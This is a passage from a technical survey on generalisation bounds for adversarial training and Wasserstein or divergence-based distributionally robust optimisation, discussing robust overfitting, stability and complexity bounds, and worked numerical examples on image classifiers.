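If kinks cause the extra term, smoothing them should remove it. Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024) confirm this in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* for two-layer networks with smooth activations and logistic loss, training only the hidden layer on the full sample. With exact attacks, the distance between two runs is of order α√T + αT/n, as in the convex case. Replacing the empirical robust risk with its Moreau envelope, the smoothed version from the previous section, removes the α√T term.

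The theorem can allow nonconvex networks because it requires the number of hidden units to be of order (αT)² or more, and a network this wide is almost convex along the path of training. The strongest form of the result needs α of order 1/√T and T of order n², so the width is of order n², which is 2.5 billion hidden units for 50,000 examples. Each smoothed step also takes a lot of computation, since it requires solving a small robust training problem.

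Xing and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less computation, adding Gaussian noise to both the weights and the inputs before computing each attack. The noise makes it unlikely that the model is close to a kink. They prove that this improves stability for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, assuming normally distributed inputs.

In a simulated regression with 10 inputs and 1,000 examples, adding noise reduced how much the gradient changed per unit of movement in w. The 99.9th percentile of this ratio fell from 323 without noise to 234 and 248 at two levels of noise, while the mean fell only from 179 to 168 and 175. The noise therefore mainly reduced rare large jumps in the gradient, as expected if the jumps come from kinks. Noise also reduced the generalisation gap of deep networks on CIFAR-10.

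### Attacks that follow the model too closely

Real attacks are only approximately optimal, and theoretical results differ on whether this helps generalisation. The bounds of Xing and colleagues include a term proportional to the attack error times αT, so a more accurate attack gives a better guarantee. By contrast, *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds that suggest a smaller generalisation gap for free adversarial training, which updates the perturbation and the classifier simultaneously instead of fully optimising each perturbation.

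The disagreement arises because the proofs make different assumptions about the error. Xing and colleagues allow it to differ arbitrarily between the two runs. But a weak attack may produce nearly the same perturbation for two similar models, in which case its weakness does not make the runs diverge.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, measure this sensitivity directly. Their expansiveness parameter q is the largest change in the perturbation per unit of change in the model, over all pairs of models more than a distance c apart. If q is finite at c = 0, their bound on the generalisation gap decreases as 1/n, whereas the bounds of Xiao and colleagues do not.

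However, the bound also grows exponentially with training. If G limits the slope and L the smoothness in both variables, it is

expected gap ≤ (1 + q)·(2G²/(nL))·Σ_{t=0}^{T} (2 + q)^t.

The step size may be as large as 1/L, and a step that large can double the distance between two training runs on a nonconvex loss, even if the attack does not depend on the model. With q = 0, G = L = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound exceeds 1 after 14 steps, so the 1/n rate is of little use with such a large factor multiplying it.

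PGD does not satisfy the condition on q, because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. A tiny change in the model can reverse that sign and move the pixel the opposite way. For such attacks, Tian and Mao need an additional term of up to 2Gρ√d_x, where d_x is the number of input values, and their bound tends to a constant as n grows. The factor 2ρ√d_x is the Euclidean distance between opposite corners of the cube of allowed perturbations, which is about 3.5 on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8/255.

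They tested the explanation by replacing the sign function with tanh(γu), a smooth function that approaches it as γ grows. Smaller values of γ produced smaller generalisation gaps. But the smoother attacks were also weaker, and networks trained on them could be vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on the training images. Part of the reduction in the gap may therefore come from lower robustness on the training set.

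The sign function also arises outside PGD, since it gives the exact optimal perturbation for the linear classifier under a per-pixel limit. Tian and Mao extend their analysis to a wider family of attacks that repeatedly maximise a linear approximation of the loss, and find that all of them have poor expansiveness.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack and found that the same attack still succeeded on test images. Test error under attack started to rise after the first reduction in the learning rate.

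Xiao and colleagues observed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 passes, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. From around the 100th pass, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images. They also continued training a robust ImageNet network for 50 passes and found that it also overfitted.

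In 2025, Tian and Mao still observed robust overfitting when training on CIFAR-10 with a three-step attack of radius 8/255. They reduced the learning rate at the 100th and 150th epochs, and test error under the same attack began to rise after the 100th.

Xiao and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the term GηαT, which is absent from the bound for ordinary training. Some of their experiments fit this account. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and radii from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The decline was close to linear in T at the smallest radius and closer to √T at large ones. But the combined bound shows that their convex theory cannot explain a linear decline, which would have to come from nonconvexity or something else outside the theory.

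The bounds fit the timing of overfitting less well. With a varying step size, αT becomes the sum of all the step sizes, and the last 100 passes of the 200-pass schedule raise that sum by only 5.5%. The corresponding quantity in the √T bounds is the square root of the sum of squared step sizes, which rises by about 0.25% over the same passes. Both terms have almost stopped growing when overfitting begins. This does not contradict the bounds, since an upper bound can be loose early in training and still hold later, but they do not explain why a smaller step size sets off the decline.

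They do not predict its size either. Training for 200 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 100, with a fixed step size of 0.01, gives αT = 1,000. GηαT then stays below 1 only if Gη is below 0.001. At a radius of 8/255, this requires G·L_z to be below 0.016, but L_z alone is ½ at w = 0 in the one-weight classifier. For any realistic network, the bound would allow a gap of 100 percentage points. The combined bound is far smaller, but it requires convexity in w.

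A bound on the gap also cannot establish by itself that test accuracy will fall. Robust test accuracy is robust training accuracy minus the gap, so it falls only when the gap grows faster than training accuracy rises. Xiao and colleagues therefore add an optimisation error of D²/(αT) + G²α, where D is the distance from the starting point to the best model. The total has a minimum at

T = D/(α·√(Gη + 2G²/n)),

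which would be the best time to stop. Neither D nor η is known in practice, so they suggest choosing the stopping time on held-out data. Their theory also gives some support to averaging the models visited during training, which halves the bound on the gap without changing the bound on the optimisation error.

### Bounds that cover every model

Uniform convergence avoids the difficulty with kinks because it does not require analysing a training run. A common tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses in a class can match random signs attached to the training examples. This analysis depends on the slope of the loss but not on its curvature.

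The linear classifier again shows what the adversary adds. Suppose the weights have Euclidean length at most B. Under a per-pixel attack, the margin is y⟨w, x⟩ − ρ‖w‖₁, and ‖w‖₁ can be as large as B√d_x. The penalty ρ‖w‖₁ is the same for every example, so it can match random signs only through their sum, which is of order √n. It therefore adds at most

ρB√d_x/(2√n)

to the complexity. The ordinary bound is B/√n times the root-mean-square length of the inputs. If this length is √d_x/2, a plausible value for images, the adversary raises the bound by the fraction ρ, or about 3% at a radius of 8/255. For a loss of fixed slope, this bound thus gives no reason to expect robust training to generalise much worse than ordinary training.

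Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) developed this approach in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* and showed that Rademacher complexity is never smaller with an attack than without one. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2019) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* that the 2018 paper's bounds grow linearly with ρ and, for neural networks, cover only ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

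Tu and colleagues use a transport map that sends each example to its worst perturbation for a given model, turning the data distribution P into a new distribution P′. The robust risk under P is the ordinary risk under P′. No example moves further than ρ, so P′ lies within Wasserstein distance ρ of P, where the distance uses the length of each move instead of half its square. The robust risk is therefore at most the worst risk over all distributions within that distance, and duality turns this bound into a sum over examples, as it did for Sinha and colleagues.

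Their theorem requires a loss between 0 and M and examples from a set of finite diameter D_Z. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model,

R(w) ≤ (1/n) Σ loss(w; z_i) + λ⁺ρ + (24C + 12√π·Λ·D_Z)/√n + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

C is an integral of covering numbers. λ⁺ is the smallest penalty per unit of distance at which the adversary gains nothing by moving any training example, so it measures how steeply the loss can rise from those examples. Λ is the width of the range of penalties that the proof must consider. It is at most M/ρ, so a strong adversary can reduce this part of the complexity. Tu and colleagues attribute this to many models performing equally badly against such an adversary.

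Replacing the per-example adversary with a Wasserstein ball overstates what the adversary can do. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and every training example is correctly classified at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. The norm-ball adversary cannot cause any errors on these examples. The Wasserstein adversary only has to keep the average move to at most 0.1, so it can push 10% of them to the boundary. The theorem's metric also treats changing a label as a move of distance 1, so this adversary can change labels, which no image attack can do.

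For neural networks, the bound multiplies the norms of all the layers by the largest layer width, which is at least the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and 50,000 examples, the complexity term is about 4,000 even if every other factor is 1. Like the stability bounds, this bound is too large to predict a gap that lies between 0 and 1.

Schmidt and co-workers proved a lower bound in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). According to Tu and colleagues, the bound shows that, for a particular distribution and per-pixel attacks, robust learning needs on the order of √d_x times as many examples as ordinary learning, whatever the classifier.

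An example with two Gaussian classes shows how such a factor can arise. The class means are θ and −θ, where every coordinate of θ is ±1, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ = k·d_x^(1/4) for a small constant k. The weights w are the average of the n training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This average estimates θ with an error of order σ/√n in each coordinate.

- On new data without an attack, the margin averages about d_x. At n = 1 its standard deviation is about σ²√d_x = k²·d_x, so for small k a single training example is enough.
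- An attack lowers the margin by ρ‖w‖₁. While the error in w is large, this is about 0.8·ρ·d_x·σ/√n, because every wrongly estimated coordinate gives the adversary something to exploit. To keep this below d_x, n must exceed about 0.64·ρ²σ², which is of order √d_x for fixed ρ.

The errors in individual coordinates largely cancel in the ordinary margin, but the adversary can use every one of them to reduce the margin. The theorem of Schmidt and co-workers holds for every classifier, not just the averaging classifier in this calculation.

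The theorem is compatible with a result of Cullina and co-workers, who showed that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers. The VC dimension determines how many examples the hardest distributions require, and for linear classifiers this number is already proportional to d_x without an attack. The Gaussian classes are easy to learn without an attack, so robustness can require more examples for them. The increase therefore depends on the distribution, and the factor √d_x cannot simply be applied to CIFAR-10.

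## Training against a fixed set of distributions

An adversary with a norm ball has a separate limit for each example. Much of the DRO literature instead sets one limit for the whole dataset: the adversary may choose any distribution Q within a radius ρ of the sample. Let P_S be the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each training example. The robust risk and its empirical counterpart are

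R_ρ(w) = max_{W_p(Q,P) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ loss(w; z) ],  R_{S,ρ}(w) = max_{W_p(Q,P_S) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ loss(w; z) ].

W_p is the Wasserstein distance with cost ‖v − z‖^p, after taking the p-th root, so ρ is a length.

There are two reasons to train this way. If the data will shift after training, or an attacker will alter them, ρ is the size of the expected change, and the quantity of interest is the generalisation gap R_ρ(w) − R_{S,ρ}(w). But DRO can also protect against sampling error alone. The aim is then to have

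E_P[ loss(w; z) ] ≤ R_{S,ρ}(w) for all w,

so that the quantity minimised in training is an upper bound on the ordinary risk. For this purpose ρ can shrink as the sample grows.

For a linear loss ⟨w, z⟩, the adversary shifts every example by a distance ρ in the direction of w, so R_{S,ρ}(w) = ⟨w, z̄⟩ + ρ‖w‖, where z̄ is the sample average. The generalisation gap is ⟨w, E[z] − z̄⟩, which doesn't depend on ρ. However, R_{S,ρ}(w) is an upper bound on the population risk ⟨w, E[z]⟩ for all w exactly when ρ is at least ‖E[z] − z̄‖. This distance is typically about 0.1 when z has 100 coordinates, each with variance 1, and there are 10,000 examples.

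### The gap at a fixed radius

Take p = 2 and let φ_γ be the priced adversary's maximal loss on one example, with cost ½‖v − z‖². The earlier duality formula becomes

R_{S,ρ}(w) = min_{γ ≥ 0} { γρ²/2 + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(w; z_i) }.

A hard limit therefore adds one parameter, γ, to the problem. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the best γ is at most 2M/ρ², because a larger γ makes the first term exceed M. On a bounded set of examples, φ_γ is Lipschitz in γ, so a grid over (w, γ) gives a uniform bound of order M√(d/n) on the gap, up to logarithms, without using strong concavity.

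The minimum over γ also makes the empirical robust risk R_{S,ρ}(w) of a fixed model too low on average, whereas in group DRO it was too high. This is because the expression in braces averages to its population value for each fixed γ, and the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages. By the same argument, the lowest empirical robust risk is on average no higher than the lowest robust risk, so the counterexample in which a poor model has a small gap has no analogue here.

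An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, give a bound designed for small radii. For smooth losses bounded by M and p ≥ 2, the gap is at most the usual bound for ordinary training, plus ρ times a term for the complexity of the losses' slopes, plus terms of order ρ². The slopes matter because they determine how much the adversary gains from a small move. The theorem shows that a weak adversary adds little to the gap of ordinary training, but it does not show that the gap vanishes at a fixed radius, because the ρ² terms do not shrink as n grows.

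### A price that depends on the sample

With a fixed penalty γ above the loss's smoothness constant L₀, the adversary's problem is μ-strongly concave for every model, with μ = γ − L₀. Under a hard limit ρ, γ instead depends on the model and the data. For small ρ, the adversary gains about sρ, where s is the root-mean-square slope of the loss at the training inputs, and the minimising γ is about s/ρ. Strong concavity is therefore guaranteed only while ρ is below roughly s/L₀. As a network fits its training data, s usually falls, and so does γ.

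In the one-weight regression used earlier, with loss (wx − y)²/2, the calculation is exact. Let r_S be the root-mean-square residual on the sample. The hard limit sets

γ = w² + |w|·r_S/ρ, so μ = |w|·r_S/ρ,

and the empirical robust risk is ½(r_S + |w|ρ)². For w = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a residual of 0.5 gives γ = 2 and μ = 1. A residual of 0.05 gives γ = 1.1 and μ = 0.1, for which κ is at least 11. At a perfect fit μ is 0 and, as under a norm ball, the risk can have a kink in w, which a fixed price above w² would have smoothed away.

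Since r_S depends on every example, replacing one example changes γ and therefore every perturbation. The stability proof for a per-example adversary does not cover this case. One remedy is to treat (w, γ) as the model and restrict γ to values above L₀. Each term φ_γ is then smooth, and the ordinary theory for stochastic gradient descent applies. But if the minimising γ lies outside this range, training minimises an upper bound on R_{S,ρ} instead of R_{S,ρ} itself.

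### Why covering the true distribution takes so much data

The simplest way to make R_{S,ρ}(w) an upper bound on the ordinary risk is to choose ρ large enough that the ball around the sample contains P. The bound then holds for every loss function at once. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used this approach in 2018. According to Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), it requires a radius of order n^(−1/max(2, d_x)) for inputs of dimension d_x.

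A volume argument shows why. Let P be uniform on the unit cube, and measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. The points within r of a given example form a cube of side 2r, so all the points within r of the sample have a volume of at most n(2r)^(d_x). For r = ½(2n)^(−1/d_x) this is ½. At least half the probability then lies further than r from every example, and any plan that turns P_S into P must carry it there. Hence

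W₁(P_S, P) ≥ ¼(2n)^(−1/d_x).

Halving this lower bound takes 2^(d_x) times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much for ten input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input dimensions and 50,000 images, the bound is 0.249, about eight times the usual attack radius of 8/255. Real images do not fill the cube, and *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* cites estimates of about 26 for the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10. Even in 26 dimensions, halving the distance takes about 67 million times as much data.

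### A radius of order 1/√n

For each model, it is enough for the ball to contain some distribution under which the expected loss is at least as high as under P. This distribution can differ between models, and the ball does not need to contain P itself. In the linear example, shifting the whole sample was enough.

Gao turns this into a theorem by assuming a transport–information inequality. For a constant τ and every distribution Q,

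W_p(Q, P) ≤ √( τ·KL(Q‖P) ),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. For p = 1 the condition amounts to tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and data in a set of diameter D_Z satisfy it with τ = 2D_Z². The condition for p = 2 is stricter, but Gaussian data meet it.

A standard bound on large deviations explains the role of the inequality. The probability that the sample average of the loss falls short of its expectation by ε is at most e^(−nK), where K is the smallest KL(Q‖P) among distributions Q with an expected loss that low. If all of them are at least ρ away from P, the inequality gives K ≥ ρ²/τ. So for a single model, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the sample average is no lower than the lowest expected loss within

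ρ = √(τt/n)

of P. If the loss has slope at most G_z in the example, it is at most G_z·ρ too low. An adversary around the sample can raise the average by the same amount, G_z·ρ, if the loss approaches its steepest slope far from the data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives this equality for p = 1 when the loss is convex in z and the examples may lie anywhere in space. The adversary's gain then offsets the sampling error.

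To cover all models, Gao adds the logarithm of a covering number to t, which gives a radius of order √(d/n) up to logarithms and a remainder of order 1/n for p = 1. The radius now depends on the number of parameters, d, instead of the input dimension. Suppose the data and the parameters each lie in a set of diameter 1, with n = 10,000 and t = 3. The radius is then 0.14 for ten parameters and 1.4 for a thousand. Because 1.4 exceeds the diameter, the second ball contains every distribution on the set where the data lie. For some classes of model, Gao also derives radii that depend less on d or not at all.

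For p = 1, Gao's main result excludes nonconstant bounded losses, because their average slope towards distant points falls to 0. For p = 2, the loss must instead have a Lipschitz gradient in z. The adversary's gain is then ρ times the root-mean-square slope, up to an error of order ρ², which is of order 1/n at this radius.

An and Gao extend the result to losses with kinks, to p between 1 and 2, and for p = 1 to dependent data such as the output of a Markov chain. They assume the loss is Lipschitz and smooth on each piece. For p above 1, its average slope must also be bounded away from 0 across all models, while for p = 1, enough examples must have nearly the steepest slope. The proof replaces the adversary with a penalty on the slope, and the error from this replacement depends on how many examples lie near a kink. If the data z have density a near a kink at 0, the error depends on the average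 of max(ρ − |z|, 0), which is aρ². With ρ of order 1/√n, the kink therefore adds only order 1/n to the remainder.

### An upper bound without a remainder

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the remainder. For p = 2, and for ρ at least of order 1/√n but below a constant that does not vanish as n grows, they prove that with high probability E_P[loss(w; z)] ≤ R_{S,ρ}(w) for all models. The proof assumes that the data lie in a bounded convex set, that the losses are twice differentiable with bounded and Lipschitz derivatives, and that the average squared slope of the loss is bounded away from 0 over all models.

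Their proof absorbs the sampling error into the radius. Suppose the minimising γ in the dual formula is at least γ_low with high probability. Replacing the sample average of φ_γ by its expectation causes an error of at most γe, where

e = max over w and γ ≥ γ_low of (E_P[φ_γ] − E_S[φ_γ])/γ,

and E_S is the average over the sample. The quantity e is of order 1/(γ_low·√n). The dual formula gives

R_{S,ρ}(w) ≥ min_γ { γ(ρ²/2 − e) + E_P[φ_γ(w; z)] },

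and the right side is the robust risk around P at the smaller radius √(ρ² − 2e). It is at least the ordinary risk as long as e ≤ ρ²/2. Since the price is about s/ρ, γ_low is of order 1/ρ and e of order ρ/√n, so a radius of order 1/√n is enough. This is where the proof needs the slope s to stay away from 0.

A larger ρ also allows for a real shift in distribution, because R_{S,ρ}(w) then bounds the expected loss under every distribution within √(ρ(ρ − ρ_n)) of P, where ρ_n is of order 1/√n. When ρ reaches a critical radius, the adversary can move all the data to the worst possible example for some model. The robust risk of that model is then the maximum of its loss and no longer depends on P. To extend the guarantee up to half the critical radius, Azizian and colleagues also assume that each loss decreases at some minimum rate away from its maxima.

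Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, drop the differentiability assumption, so their guarantees cover ReLU networks, and they allow any continuous transport cost. They too require bounded data, a bounded parameter set and a positive critical radius. They describe their rate as 1/√n, but their ρ limits the average transport cost itself, not a root of it. When the cost is squared distance, a ρ of order 1/√n corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of order n^(−1/4).

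This slower rate is unavoidable without a condition on the slope, as the following example shows. Let the data form two tight clusters at distance 1, equally likely, with loss 0 around one and loss 1 around the other. At n = 10,000, the share of the sample in the cluster with loss 1 has a standard deviation of 0.005. Small moves don't change the loss, so the adversary must move probability from one cluster to the other, and with p = 2 it can move only a fraction of about ρ². At ρ = 1/√n = 0.01, that raises the loss by 0.0001. Offsetting one standard deviation requires ρ to be about 0.07, and in general ρ must be of order n^(−1/4). With p = 1 the adversary can move a fraction ρ, so ρ of order 1/√n is enough.

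The constants are another obstacle. Le and Malick give an explicit lower bound on γ_low only for linear models, and otherwise prove only that it is positive. Their bound for logistic regression shrinks exponentially with the product of the data's diameter and the largest squared length of the weights, and the required radius contains 1/γ_low². Even if γ_low and the maximum loss are both 1 and the covering integral is √d, the theorem requires n to exceed about 590,000·d divided by the square of the critical radius.

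### Reweighting the examples

An adversary limited by a divergence can only change the weights q_1, …, q_n of the training examples. If P is continuous, no reweighted sample equals P, so such a set never contains the true distribution, however large its radius. It can still bound the risk. Duchi and Namkoong show this in *Variance-Based Regularization with Convex Objectives* (2019) for the chi-square limit

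(1/(2n)) Σ (n·q_i − 1)² ≤ t/n.

Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i, between 0 and M, with sample mean ℓ̄ and variance V_S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the adversary can raise the average to at most

ℓ̄ + √(2t·V_S/n).

The adversary reaches this value with weights q_i = (1 + a(ℓ_i − ℓ̄))/n, where a = √(2t/(n·V_S)), if none of them is negative. If some are negative, the adversary can use a = 1/M instead and fall short by at most Mt/(2n). The robust value is therefore the mean plus a multiple of the standard error, as in a one-sided confidence bound.

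Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors on 100 examples and t = 3. Then ℓ̄ = 0.1, V_S = 0.09 and the adversary adds √(6 · 0.09/100) = 0.073 to the error. It gives each misclassified example a weight of 0.0173 and each correctly classified example a weight of 0.0092, so the robust error is 0.173. Replacing the chi-square limit with KL(Q‖P_S) ≤ 0.03 gives a robust error of 0.181.

For a bound that covers all models, Duchi and Namkoong increase t by the logarithm of a covering number. The true risk is then at most the robust value plus a term of order Mt/n. It follows that the trained model's risk is at most the lowest value over w of

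E_P[loss] + 2√(2t·Var(loss)/n),

again up to order Mt/n. If some model has both low risk and low variance, the excess risk can fall almost like 1/n.

The remainder is necessary. A classifier with a true error of 1% has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 examples. If it makes none, the robust error is 0 at every radius, because reweighting the sample cannot add errors. Reversing the divergence to KL(P_S‖Q) ≤ 0.03 lets Q put probability outside the sample, and the robust error becomes just under 3%.

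The theorems for a shared adversary with fixed v and μ do not apply directly to these weights. With a price λ on the chi-square divergence in place of a limit, the objective is

Σ q_i·ℓ_i − (λn/2) Σ (q_i − 1/n)²,

which has μ = λn. In the rescaled weights n·q_i, μ is λ/n instead. Both change with the sample size, as does the number of variables. Worse, the proof for a shared adversary compares its best answer on the sample with its best answer on the population, and the population adversary here chooses a function of z, not a vector of n weights.

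Duality again leaves an ordinary minimisation. The penalised robust value equals

min_η (1/n) Σ { η + (λ/2)·[ (1 + (ℓ_i − η)/λ)₊² − 1 ] },

where the subscript + replaces negative values by 0. The n weights have become one extra parameter η. The robust loss is also no rougher for large n. If the ordinary loss has slope at most G and smoothness constant L₀ in w, the curvature of the robust loss is at most about L₀ + G²/λ. A hard limit, however, sets λ = √(n·V_S/(2t)) when all the weights are positive. As training makes the losses more equal, V_S falls and the adversary's problem loses its curvature, as it did with the Wasserstein limit.

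### Wasserstein and KL limits together

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation* combines a Wasserstein set with a KL set. The adversary first moves the sample to a distribution Q″ with W_p(P_S, Q″) ≤ ρ and then chooses any Q with KL(Q″‖Q) ≤ b. The Wasserstein radius ρ accounts for attacks, and the KL radius b accounts for sampling error.

Unlike a small Wasserstein ball, this set can contain P. Cut the data set into m small cells, and let Q″ have the sample's share of probability in each cell but P's distribution within it. Turning the sample into Q″ moves each example only within its cell. The remaining difference between Q″ and P is in the m shares, and their divergence shrinks as n grows. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that the robust training loss bounds the ordinary risk of every model with probability at least

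1 − e^(−bn)·(4/δ)^m, where δ = (ρ/(D_Z + 1))^p

and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the data set. The theorem needs no slope bound, smoothness or bounded loss, and it does not depend on d. A second version bounds the risk under norm-ball attacks of size ρ if training uses a slightly larger Wasserstein budget.

The theorem is informative only if b exceeds m·ln(4/δ)/n, and m can be so large that this condition is impractical, even with the low intrinsic dimension that the paper argues makes it practical. If CIFAR-10 is modelled as a 26-dimensional cube of side 1, with p = 1 and ρ = 8/255, then δ is 0.016, m is about 10³⁹ and b must exceed about 10³⁵. By comparison, b = 1 is already enough for the adversary to put 63% of the probability on the single worst example.

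In the paper's experiments, Wasserstein training alone showed robust overfitting soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. Adding the KL budget substantially reduced this overfitting and improved robustness on test data, with little extra computation. The improvement may occur because a small KL budget shifts weight towards examples with high loss, but the theorem's guarantee does not explain it.

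### Losses without a Lipschitz constant

Bounding the worst case around a sample by G_z·ρ fails for losses with unbounded slope. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the slope with a growth curve. Let Δ(t) be the most that the loss can rise, on any training example, when that example moves by at most t. For p = 1 the adversary chooses moves with an average length of at most ρ. If C is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below Δ, Jensen's inequality gives

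R_{S,ρ}(w) − R_{S,0}(w) ≤ C(ρ).

For other p, the same argument applies to Δ as a function of t^p. The loss √|z| has infinite slope at 0, but it never rises by more than √t when z moves by t, so C(0.01) = 0.1. The bound also covers the error rate, which jumps at the decision boundary. If every example is correctly classified and lies at distance m from the boundary, then C(ρ) = ρ/m for ρ ≤ m, and Chu's matching lower bound shows that this value is exact. For p = 2, the value is (ρ/m)².

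Taking the maximum over examples can make the certificate very loose. With m = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the certificate is 0.1, but one example at distance 0.01 from the boundary raises it to 1, although the true worst case hardly changes. Larger samples are more likely to contain such an example. Chu reports that a version for neural networks was tighter than Lipschitz and gradient certificates in a regression experiment on real data.

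This certificate concerns only distributions near the sample. For new data, Chu bounds the difference between the Rademacher complexities with and without an attack by a similar concave quantity divided by √n, and reports that the dependence on input diameter, network width and depth disappears. Such a bound cannot hold for every class of losses, so the result must depend on the structure of the class. Suppose all the losses are 0 on the training examples, but for each subset of the examples, some loss rises to 1 right next to the examples in that subset and no others. The ordinary complexity is then 0 and the complexity under attack is ½ at every sample size, but the concave quantity is at most 1, so the bound shrinks to 0 as n grows.
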